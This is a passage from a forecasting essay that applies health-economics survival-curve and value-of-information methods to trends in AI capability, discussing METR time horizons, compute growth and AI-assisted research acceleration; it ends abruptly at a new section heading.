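In an earlier backtest, Ho and colleagues used only a straight line, fitted to the leading AI models' capability up to September 2024. Its forecast for the next year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose the least favorable cut-off date, just as reasoning models arrived, and every model that advanced the frontier after it was a reasoning model.

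"Slightly" refers to their capability scale. A gap of 0.2 units on this scale, which was about the distance between the best AI model and the tenth best, doubles the time horizon by their conversion. A small miss on the scale can therefore matter a good deal to someone planning around time horizons.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a better test of judgement because nobody could adjust it afterwards. Its median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and its 80th percentile was about 40. Cotra had raised the median from the long-run trend's figure of somewhat less than 20 hours, making it an informal average of two trends. Giving a quarter of the weight to a doubling every four months and the rest to the long-run rate produces roughly the same forecast.

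By November, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long. If that means 40 hours, the median was 0.7 doublings too low and the long-run trend was at least one doubling too low. Stronger AI models have come out since, so the year will probably end above the 80th percentile, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should see results above the 80th percentile one time in five, so this one doesn't show that the range was too narrow. METR's own staff weren't expecting much more, since ten of them, in an informal poll about the same date, gave an average probability of 29% to a record above 32 hours.

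The same January forecasts included a median of 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was close to a plain linear extrapolation, since the record stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, as reported by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Two newer AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

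So a straight line did well on one measure in the same year that it did badly on the other. The index also hides differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, a gap equal to nearly five months of progress at 15.5 points a year. A curve's success on one series therefore doesn't necessarily justify giving it the same weight on another.

A more surprising miss was a forecast of what AI models can do without first writing out their reasoning. A research team fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026, and their median forecast had the time horizon for such work passing 7 minutes by 2028 and reaching 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months the team tested GPT-6 Astra and estimated in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* that its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose, with a wider range of 8 minutes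 to an hour, because the model nearly saturated their tasks. Even at 8 minutes, AI would have passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early.

Some errors have been in the opposite direction. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings lower. A year before the 24-hour forecast, the same forecaster had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in a survey. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI's o3, announced a week after the survey forecast, raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%.

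The AI 2027 scenario also looks too fast on one comparison. Naam calculates that its time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own staff's work, and 114 times as long as Google's. Most of that difference comes from the gap between benchmarks and real work, which is 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Dividing by that gap leaves the scenario about three times too high even as a forecast of benchmark performance, or roughly one and a half doublings. That error is modest for a curve that becomes infinite within a few years of its starting date, but the curve would differ most from rival curves at dates that are still in the future.

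These cases are a biased sample, because people write about forecasts that failed in interesting ways. They show errors of one or two doublings within a year, some too high and some too low. The simplest straight lines tended to be too low, while the more dramatic scenarios tended to be too high. Outcomes between the candidate forecasts favor averaging, provided the forecaster includes candidates on both sides.

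### An average against its members

None of these AI tests compares the accuracy of a weighted average with that of the individual curves in it, and none counts how often a method's intervals contained the true value. Epoch's study already produces eight forecasts at every cut-off, so a researcher could add both measures with little extra work. They would fix the candidate curves and the weighting rule in advance, calculate the weights at each cut-off from the data up to then, and score the average the same way as the individual curves.

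METR's published figures allow a small backtest with two curves and one cut-off. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024 to about every four months. A forecaster could have extended both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and averaged them with equal weight on the log scale.

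| Later AI model | Months ahead | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Average | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 2.6 hours | 6.1 hours | 4.0 hours | 12 hours |

The root mean square error is 1.5 doublings for the long-run trend, 0.6 for the faster trend and 1.0 for their average. The average was clearly more accurate than the long-run trend, which was based on six years of data, but less accurate than the faster trend, which was based on one, because every outcome was above both trends' forecasts. Adding an even faster curve would have helped but not solved the problem. A curve whose first doubling took four months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the last, would have given a forecast of 7.7 hours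 for Opus 4.6.

Averaging improved the intervals more. Suppose each trend's forecasts have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The 80% intervals around the long-run trend then contain none of the three outcomes, although the one for GPT-5 misses by only three minutes. The intervals from the average contain the outcomes for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6, and the four-month trend's intervals contain the same two. Averaging would therefore have given a forecaster who couldn't tell in March 2025 which trend would continue much of the benefit of using the better one.

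Three releases forecast from one date amount to little more than a single test, and a different starting date could favor the slower trend. The last outcome, for Opus 4.6, is also the least certain. METR's 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours, so the four-month trend's forecast of 6.1 hours may not have been a miss. The average's forecast of 4.0 hours is below the interval.

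## Which parts of the medical method carry over to AI trends

A backtest on three releases is too small to show whether averaging works for AI trends, so a forecaster also needs to ask whether the conditions that make the method reasonable in medicine hold for AI. It is possible to take a weighted average of forecasts in any field, but health economists also rely on facts about patients and death, and several of these have no counterpart in AI.

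| What the method relies on | Cancer trial | AI trend | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations are nearly independent | Hundreds of patients | A few dozen record-setting AI models from a few developers | Only with wider errors |
| Incomplete observations still count | Analysts censor patients who are alive at the end | Forecasters can censor AI models above the task ceiling | Yes |
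| The outcome has a known end | Everyone dies eventually | Nobody agrees on a ceiling | No |
| Outside data cover the later years | Life tables | Growth in computing power | In part |
| Early cases don't affect later ones | A patient's death doesn't change the disease | AI models help to build their successors | No |

### Related AI models instead of separate patients

*Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models* (Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the same 686 women with breast cancer as Kearns and colleagues, but counts only deaths, of which there were 171. After the analyst adjusts for age and cancer grade, one woman's death helps little in predicting when another will die.

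AI models are much more closely related. According to Epoch AI's table, seven models without step-by-step reasoning set records between May 2024 and February 2025. All seven came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and two were updates of a model already on the list. The best score rose by only about seven points from the first of these models to the sixth, while the intervals around some individual scores were 9 to 13 points wide.

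Developers also copy each other's advances, so when one release is above the trend, the next probably will be too. If the errors of successive releases have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the slope fitted to 15 evenly spaced releases is 2.2 times what it would be with independent errors. The 15 releases then provide about as much information on the growth rate as seven independent ones would.

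AIC weights need a similar correction, because the likelihood counts every release as separate evidence. If two curves have the same number of parameters and AICs four points apart, the worse curve gets 12% of the weight. Dividing the gap by 2.2 raises the worse curve's share to 29%. So the method still works despite this difference between patients and AI models, but with wider intervals and more even weights.

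### Life tables and excess hazards

Survival can only fall, and it ends at zero, which limits how wrong a medical forecast can be. Even an analyst who badly overestimates how long 60-year-old patients will survive won't predict another hundred years. The longest AI time horizon so far can only rise, but it has no known upper limit, so the error in forecasting it has no known limit either.

Health economists can narrow the forecast further with life tables, which give death rates in the general population by age, sex and calendar year. An excess-hazard model builds these rates into the curve. It splits a patient's hazard *h*(*t*) into a background part *h*\*(*t*), taken from the life table, and an excess part λ(*t*), which the analyst estimates from the trial:

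*h*(*t*) = *h*\*(*t*) + λ(*t*)

Overall survival is then the survival of similar people in the general population, *S*\*(*t*), multiplied by the patients' survival relative to them, *R*(*t*):

*S*(*t*) = *S*\*(*t*) × *R*(*t*)

An invented patient starts treatment at 70, when the background hazard is 2% a year and the cancer adds 10%, for a total of 12%. At 80 the background is 5% and the cancer adds 1%, so the total has halved to 6%. At 90 the background alone is 16%. A standard curve fitted to the first few years would probably keep falling indefinitely. In the excess-hazard model, the total can never drop below the background, and the analyst extrapolates only the excess, which usually has a simpler shape. In an example that Sweeting and colleagues sketch, the total hazard changes direction twice, at 3 and 11 years, and the excess hazard only once.

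They tested the approach on the breast cancer data, which covered at most 7.3 years. Seven standard curves gave estimates of mean survival over 30 years ranging from 7.5 to 14.3 years. Adding life tables reduced the disagreement somewhat, but it shrank substantially only when the curves also assumed that some patients were cured, so that their excess hazard went to zero.

Much of the agreement therefore came from assuming a cure. Sweeting and colleagues recommend this assumption only where a cure is plausible, and warn that the estimated share of cured patients can be unstable. A forecaster could likewise make AI growth curves agree by giving them all the same ceiling, but that would add no evidence for the forecast.

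A life table works because millions of people have already lived through the ages that the trial's patients haven't reached. No population of AI industries has already been through the next ten years, so this part of the medical method does not carry over. That is a large loss, because the life table covers the period that the trial doesn't.

### Growth in computing power as a substitute

The growth of computing power (compute) is probably the closest thing AI has to a life table. Developers need compute to train AI models, run experiments and serve users, and outsiders can estimate it from chip sales without measuring capability. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

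Other measures of compute give different rates. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures the capacity to run AI agents, which also grows as chips become better suited to the work. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by You, reports growth in spending by individual developers. The last column below divides the recent growth of the time horizon, about 3.3 doublings a year, by the growth of each measure.

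| Measure of compute | Growth in a year | Doublings in a year | Time-horizon doublings for each doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| All chips in use | 3.3 times | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's spending | 3 times | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's spending | 4 times | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A forecaster could use one of these ratios to convert a compute forecast into a capability forecast. For example, if growth in chip sales slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a ratio of 2.5 would imply that the time horizon doubles about every eight months.

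But the ratio hasn't stayed constant. In 2024 the time horizon doubled every 185 days, or about twice a year, which is 1.5 doublings for each doubling of chip sales. By November 2026 the ratio was 2.5. Chip sales had kept growing at about the same rate, so someone in 2024 who knew future chip sales perfectly would still have missed the speed-up.

Compute is more useful for working out which trends can't continue. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If that grew fourfold each year, it would reach $640 billion after two years and about $10 trillion after four, roughly a third of the annual output of the United States. A forecaster can be confident that this growth in spending will slow within a few years, though better chips would mean that growth in compute slows less.

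Chip sales also point to slower growth in compute. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of chips can't keep growing 3.3-fold, because the stock is the sum of past sales and its growth rate must approach theirs. Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity over one year suggests that this slowdown has largely happened already. Compute data can therefore partly replace the life table, since they give reasons to expect a slowdown in one input and some idea of when, but they don't determine the level of capability or rule out faster progress from better methods.

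### AI models that help to build their successors

Patients in a trial don't alter the disease, so the hazard in year five doesn't depend on what the first patients did. AI models, however, now write code and run experiments for the people who build the next models. If this help speeds up research, the growth rate depends on how capable models already are, and a curve fitted to the years before AI helped much may predict later years poorly.

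The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included unreleased Anthropic models.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each AI model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast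 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes AI models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The 1.4 estimate is probably the better starting point for forecasting the best AI model from any developer. Epoch's own index suggests something similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 20 points above the January record after about ten months, or one and a half times the old pace. The score is also five points above Cotra's median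 forecast for the end of the year.

Unreleased AI models affected the result too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with the release of Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast, because a jump raises every later value by the same amount, while faster growth adds more each year. A forecaster who has only public releases has a series that runs some months behind the frontier.

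#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

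In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this is compatible with overall progress going twice as fast. Capability grows through training compute and better methods. If both normally contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If progress on methods depends on the square root of each, tripling its pace with the same compute takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates four to nine times at this step, then raises this to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

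The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, since the calculation allows a wide range and METR gave the polls little weight. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used a different method, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

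Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that confidential details could help other companies speed up their work. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but outsiders can't repeat its reasoning on the cause. A forecaster should therefore treat the 80% as an expert judgement to use when setting probabilities, not as another data point to fit.

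#### What feedback would do to the curve

If the speed-up feeds on itself, the natural candidate is a hyperbola. Its parameter *m* is the number of times the time horizon must double for the pace of growth to double (about 6.6 for the AI 2027 curve). Between Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, the time horizon doubled about three times, from around five hours to around 40. If the pace of growth nearly doubled over that period, and feedback caused all of that increase, *m* would be close to 3 and growth would speed up even more sharply than in AI 2027.

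Time horizons themselves don't show this. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, already put growth at about tenfold a year, and METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November is the same rate. The comparison is rough because of the new tasks, but it gives no sign that the pace doubled between the two estimates.

The same post gives a reason to expect slower growth. Developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once this takes up a sizable share of their compute, it can't keep growing faster than compute as a whole, so the post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Cotra's calculation also includes a factor that slows growth, because researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep progress at its new rate.

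Feedback therefore breaks the medical method's assumption, but it doesn't show what the forecaster should assume instead. A forecaster can reasonably add a hyperbola to the candidate curves, but shouldn't weight it by past fit alone, because AI models contributed little to AI research for most of the period the data cover.

### Survival curves for tasks

There is one place where survival analysis applies to AI almost unchanged. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an AI model working through a task faces a constant hazard. Every minute of human work in the task carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the attempt. Failure takes the place of death and task length takes the place of time. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

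*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The time horizon *h* is then a half-life. Each further *h* of task length halves the chance of success, so *h* determines the horizon for every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 × *h*, and the 99% horizon is about *h*/69.

For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's estimate is about 70 minutes. A Weibull curve can accommodate the difference because its hazard can change over the task:

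*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. With κ at 0.49, the curve passes through both of METR's figures for Opus 4.6, and a κ of 0.49 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The table compares this curve with a constant hazard and with METR's own formula.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.49 | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 93% | 80% | 80% |
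| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 29% | 33% |
| 400 hours | Almost 0% | 2% | 11% |

A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the overall hazard fall as attempts go on, even if the hazard within each task is constant. Failures on the hard tasks come early, so the attempts that survive are mostly on easy ones. Survival analysts call this frailty. A falling hazard therefore doesn't establish that the AI model becomes more reliable as it gets further into a task. GPT-5's largely all-or-nothing results on tasks of around two hours suggest that much of the fall comes from differences between tasks.

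Existing data hardly distinguish the Weibull curve from METR's formula. In Barry's test at METR on held-out families of tasks, the two did similarly well. The last two rows of the table are for tasks longer than any in METR's old suite, so those rows extrapolate beyond the data, as a survival curve does when it is extended past the end of a trial.

Each of these curves describes one AI model's performance on tasks of different lengths. A capability forecast predicts how *h* changes from one AI model to the next over calendar time, and neither κ nor the quality of the fit is evidence about that. An AI model with a constant hazard could belong to a series whose progress is accelerating, steady or about to stall.

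The task curve does matter when a forecaster needs a high success rate. Suppose *h* doubles every 3.6 months and κ stays the same. After the 50% horizon reaches a given length, the 99% horizon needs 6.1 more doublings to reach that length under a constant hazard, which takes 22 months. With κ at 0.49, it needs 12.6 doublings, which takes almost four years. A company that needs reliable unsupervised work could therefore get the growth curve right and still be wrong by about two years because it assumed the wrong task curve.

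### Three ways to widen the interval

Most of the assumptions that fail make standard intervals too narrow. Forecasters can correct for this in three ways, and an example shows how much each one matters. In the example, fifteen AI models, evenly spaced over four years, lie around a straight line with errors of half a doubling. The time horizon has grown by 2.25 doublings a year, and extending the line gives a forecast of 800 hours two years from now. The 80% interval is 440 to 1,400 hours if it allows only for the uncertainty in the line and the error in the next measurement.

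**Dependence.** The forecaster can enlarge the line's standard error to allow for correlated releases, using the correlation of 0.5 from earlier. The forecaster could also resample whole groups of related AI models instead of single ones. METR resamples families of tasks in this way, but grouping AI models by developer would leave very few groups to resample.

To allow for a **trend break**, the forecaster states how likely the growth rate is to change during the forecast and by how much. The record since 2019 arguably contains two breaks, one in early 2024 and one around October 2025 (Epoch AI also found that capabilities had accelerated). Two in seven years is a rate of 0.29 a year, which implies about a 40% chance of at least one in the next two years. Both breaks sped up growth, but there are also reasons to expect a slowdown. In the example, the pace has a 20% chance of doubling a year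 from now and a 20% chance of halving.

**Discrepancy.** The statistician David Draper argued in 1995 that analysts who choose one model and treat it as true understate their uncertainty. Averaging over several models helps, but the true model may not be among them. Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley, who work on health economic models, therefore add a discrepancy term, an explicit allowance for the difference between a model's output and reality. The size of this term is a matter of judgement. The example uses a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one doubling after two years.

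| Correction | 80% interval with this correction alone | 80% interval with this and the corrections above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 to 1,400 hours | 440 to 1,400 hours |
| Correlated releases | 380 to 1,700 hours | 380 to 1,700 hours |
| Possible trend break | 330 to 3,800 hours | 300 to 3,900 hours |
| Discrepancy | 280 to 2,300 hours | 220 to 4,600 hours |

Together, they widen the interval from 1.7 doublings to 4.4. Dependence matters least, although it is the only one a statistician could estimate from the data. The possible break accounts for most of the increase at the upper end. The result is sensitive to the probabilities, and two past breaks are too few to rule out a chance of another break half or one and a half times as high.

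One way to make the discrepancy less arbitrary is to let the growth rate drift. Kearns and colleagues describe dynamic survival models, in which the coefficients change a little in each period and the analyst chooses settings that minimize the error of short forecasts within the record. If the growth rate of a capability trend wanders at random, with changes over a year that have a standard deviation of *s*, the resulting error in the level after *t* years has a standard deviation of

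*s* × √(*t*³/3)

With *s* at 0.6 doublings a year, this is 0.35 doublings after one year, about 1 after two and 2.8 after four. The allowance should therefore grow faster than the forecast distance. However, dynamic models have not been proven better. In the breast cancer data, the flexible models that Kearns and colleagues tried gave more plausible extrapolations than the standard curves, but these were not more accurate.

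A forecaster who averages several curves can apply the corrections to each curve before combining them, but has to avoid counting acceleration twice. Growth already speeds up in a quadratic or a hyperbola. Adding a 20% chance of a sudden doubling in pace to either one will make the top of the combined interval too high, so it makes sense to apply most of the upward breaks to the straight line.

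## Calculating the value of a longer follow-up

Health economists value further observation by how much it would improve a particular decision, on average, because a wide interval is not in itself a reason to wait for more data. A company might make the same choice whether the time horizon in two years is 220 hours or 4,600, in which case better data would not help it choose.

### What information is worth to a decision

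Health bodies compare treatments by net benefit, which is the health a treatment brings minus the health the same money could bring to other patients. Suppose a health body gives equal weight to two curves for a new drug. Compared with standard care, the drug's net benefit is 6 months of healthy life per patient if the log-normal curve is right and −2 months if the Weibull curve is right. The average is 2 months, so the health body should approve the drug if it has to decide today.

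If it could first learn which curve was right, it would approve the drug under the log-normal curve and gain 6 months, or reject it under the Weibull curve and gain nothing. That comes to 3 months on average. The extra month is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If NB(*a*, θ) is the net benefit of option *a* when the unknown facts (the curve and its parameters) are θ, and E is an average over everything that might be true, then

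EVPI = E[ maxₐ NB(*a*, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ NB(*a*, θ) ]

In the first term, the decision maker learns θ before picking the best option, whereas in the second they have to pick a single option without knowing θ.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it might change the decision. If the Weibull curve gave a net benefit of 1 month instead of −2, the two curves would still be five months apart, but the health body would approve the drug under either one, so the EVPI would be zero.

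Real data never remove all uncertainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing a stated amount of further data, *x*, before deciding:

EVSI = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[ NB(*a*, θ) | *x* ] ] − maxₐ E[ NB(*a*, θ) ]

Suppose another year of follow-up would point to the right curve 80% of the time. If it points to the log-normal curve, the drug's expected net benefit rises to 4.4 months. If it points to the Weibull curve, the expected net benefit falls to −0.4 months, so the health body rejects the drug and the net benefit is zero. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 2.2 months. Without the extra follow-up, the expected net benefit is 2.0 months, so the EVSI is 0.2 months.

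If the data would be right only 70% of the time, the EVSI is zero. A result pointing to the Weibull curve would lower the drug's expected net benefit to 0.4 months, which is still positive, so the health body would approve it. In this example, data that are right less than 75% of the time can provide evidence about which curve is correct but can't change the decision.

To find out whether data are worth collecting, analysts multiply the EVSI by the number of patients whose treatment depends on the decision, *P*, and subtract the costs. The result is the expected net benefit of sampling:

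ENBS = *P* × EVSI − cost of collecting the data − health lost through any delay

With 10,000 patients, an EVSI of 0.2 months per patient is worth about 167 years of healthy life. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) estimates *P*, the number of patients who can benefit, by adding up the patients expected in each future year and discounting the later ones. *P* shrinks as follow-up gets longer, because patients treated before the results arrive can't benefit from them.

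The value of perfect information is worth calculating first, because it is much easier to calculate than the value of real data and real data can't be worth more. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this as a stopping rule for trials. Researchers can stop without calculating the value of the real data if continuing to the next analysis wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed all uncertainty.

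### Simulating the next months of data

Vervaart, Strong and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, showed how to calculate EVSI for a trial that is already under way, when analysts don't know which survival curve is right. The full version of their method has six steps:

1. Draw one of the candidate curves at random, with a probability equal to its AIC weight.
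2. Draw values for that curve's parameters from a distribution around the best fit.
3. Treat this curve as the truth, and simulate when each patient still alive in the trial will die. Censor anyone who outlives the proposed follow-up.
4. Treat the simulated data as real, and update both the parameters of every candidate curve and the weights.
5. Calculate the expected net benefit of each treatment from the updated average, choose the better treatment and record its figure.
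6. Repeat this thousands of times, average the recorded figures, and subtract the expected net benefit of the best choice today.

Step 3 simulates only patients who have survived so far. If *S*(*t*) is the share of patients alive at month *t*, a patient alive at month 12 has probability *S*(24)/*S*(12) of being alive at month 24. Dividing by *S*(12) keeps the analyst from counting the first year's evidence twice.

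Some flexible curves have no convenient formula for drawing survival times. *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information* (Vervaart, Aas and colleagues, 2023) uses a table of survival probabilities instead. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1, such as 0.32, and finds the time at which 32% of patients are still alive. This works for any curve, including one in which the treatment's effect fades.

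The new weights in step 4 come from Bayes' theorem. If *m*ₖ is the probability that curve *k* gave to the simulated data, averaged over its plausible parameter values, then

new *w*ₖ = *w*ₖ*m*ₖ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*m*ⱼ

For example, suppose 170 patients are alive at month 12, and two curves have equal weights. The first curve implies that 15% of them will die in the next year, and the second implies 10%. If 26 die in the simulation, that result is about ten times as probable under the first curve as under the second, so the first curve's weight rises to 91%. If 21 die, the result is almost equally probable under both curves, and the weights hardly change. This example treats each curve's death rate as known. When the rates are uncertain, each curve is consistent with a wider range of results, and the data usually change the weights less.

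### The regression shortcut

Step 4 takes most of the computing time. Vervaart and colleagues simulated 6,000 datasets per treatment, and for each dataset they drew 2,000 updated parameter values for each of four curves. That is 48 million draws per treatment for a single length of follow-up. Computing all their results took 289,211 seconds, or more than three days.

Their shortcut took 37 seconds, about 8,000 times faster, because it skips the updating. When the analyst simulates a dataset, they know the mean survival under the curve that produced it, so they store that mean. They then summarize the dataset by the number of deaths and the total time patients spent at risk. After 6,000 simulations, they fit a smooth surface that predicts the stored mean from those two numbers.

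The height of the surface at any point is the average survival across the simulated futures that produced similar data. This is the survival the analyst would expect after seeing such data, so it can replace step 4. The simulation weights the curves automatically, because a curve that often produces 26 deaths supplies many of the simulated futures with about 26 deaths. For each dataset, the analyst reads one value from the surface for each treatment, takes the higher of the two, and finishes with step 6.

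The shortcut's answers were always within 0.1 months of the full method's. Going from one curve to four added a second to the shortcut's running time and about 73 hours to the full method's.

### Four curves after a year of follow-up

Vervaart and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 200 patients in each of two arms and 12 months of follow-up. The aim was to choose the treatment with the longer mean survival over 20 years, ignoring costs. They generated one set of data from Weibull and gamma distributions in which the hazard rises throughout, and another in which it falls throughout. They fitted four curves to each arm. The table shows the results for the rising hazard.

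| Curve | Weight, new treatment | Mean survival, new treatment | Weight, standard care | Mean survival, standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.26 | 51 months | 0.28 | 44 months |
| Gamma | 0.26 | 58 months | 0.28 | 49 months |
| Log-normal | 0.22 | 110 months | 0.18 | 98 months |
| Log-logistic | 0.26 | 79 months | 0.27 | 71 months |
| Average | | 73 months | | 62 months |

The curves fit the new treatment's data about equally well, with AIC scores within half a point of each other, but the highest estimate of mean survival is more than twice the lowest. On average the new treatment adds 10.6 months, so a health body deciding immediately would choose it. The next table shows the average gain per patient, in months, from waiting for more data before choosing.

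| Further follow-up | Rising hazard, Weibull only | Rising hazard, four curves | Falling hazard, Weibull only | Falling hazard, four curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.25 | 7.50 | 4.41 | 6.69 |
| 24 months | 4.58 | 8.75 | 5.20 | 8.09 |
| 36 months | 4.68 | 9.43 | 5.45 | 8.71 |
| 48 months | 4.74 | 9.77 | 5.55 | 8.96 |
| Perfect information | 4.93 | 10.32 | 6.33 | 9.97 |

An analyst who assumes the Weibull curve is right would therefore undervalue another year of follow-up by more than 40% in the rising-hazard trial. The returns to longer follow-up also diminish quickly. With four curves, the first extra year provides 73% of the value of perfect information, and the fourth extra year adds only 0.34 months.

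Part of the difference between one curve and four arises because Vervaart and colleagues fitted and weighted the two arms separately. When both arms use the same curve, every curve puts the new treatment ahead, by 7 to 12 months. But a simulation can pair a Weibull curve for the new treatment (51 months) with a log-normal curve for standard care (98 months), which makes standard care look far better. With all parameters fixed at their best fit, these mismatched pairs alone produce an EVPI of about 7 months. That figure would be zero if each simulation used the same curve for both arms. An analyst who expects the hazard to have a similar shape in both groups should link the draws for the two arms, and would probably find that longer follow-up is worth less.

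### How long the trial should continue

Follow-up should continue until another month would cost more than it is worth. Vervaart and colleagues assumed that five new patients a month would need treatment for ten years, and that running the trial cost the equivalent of five months of life each month. Here is a rough calculation for the rising hazard, without discounting.

| Further follow-up | Patients still to be treated | Value of the data (months of life) | Cost of the trial | Net benefit |
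|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 540 | 4,050 | 60 | 3,990 |
| 24 months | 480 | 4,200 | 120 | 4,080 |
| 36 months | 420 | 3,960 | 180 | 3,780 |
| 48 months | 360 | 3,520 | 240 | 3,280 |

The net benefit peaks at 22 months for the rising hazard and 23 for the falling one, or at 14 and 17 if patients can't have the new treatment while the trial continues. Vervaart and colleagues originally put the best lengths at 47 and 50 months because of an error in calculating the benefit across all patients, which they fixed in *Corrigendum to “An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information”* (2023). The error did not affect the values per patient in the earlier table.

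Vervaart later applied the method to a real NICE appraisal, of pembrolizumab with axitinib for advanced kidney cancer. Only 156 of the trial's 861 patients had died by then. Vervaart averaged two curves that the NICE committee had considered, an exponential and a log-logistic, and allowed for the possibility that the treatment's effect would fade. With 277 new patients a month and a decision that would matter for seven and a half years, the best option was to follow the trial for 18 more months while patients received the drug, compared with the roughly 31 months implied by the trial's own plan.

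The result depends on the drug's price. The combination was not worth its list price, so Vervaart assumed a lower one that made it only just cost-effective, a price companies often arrange. New data can easily overturn such a close decision, so they are worth more than they would be if the drug were clearly cost-effective or far too expensive.

### Futures that none of the curves produce

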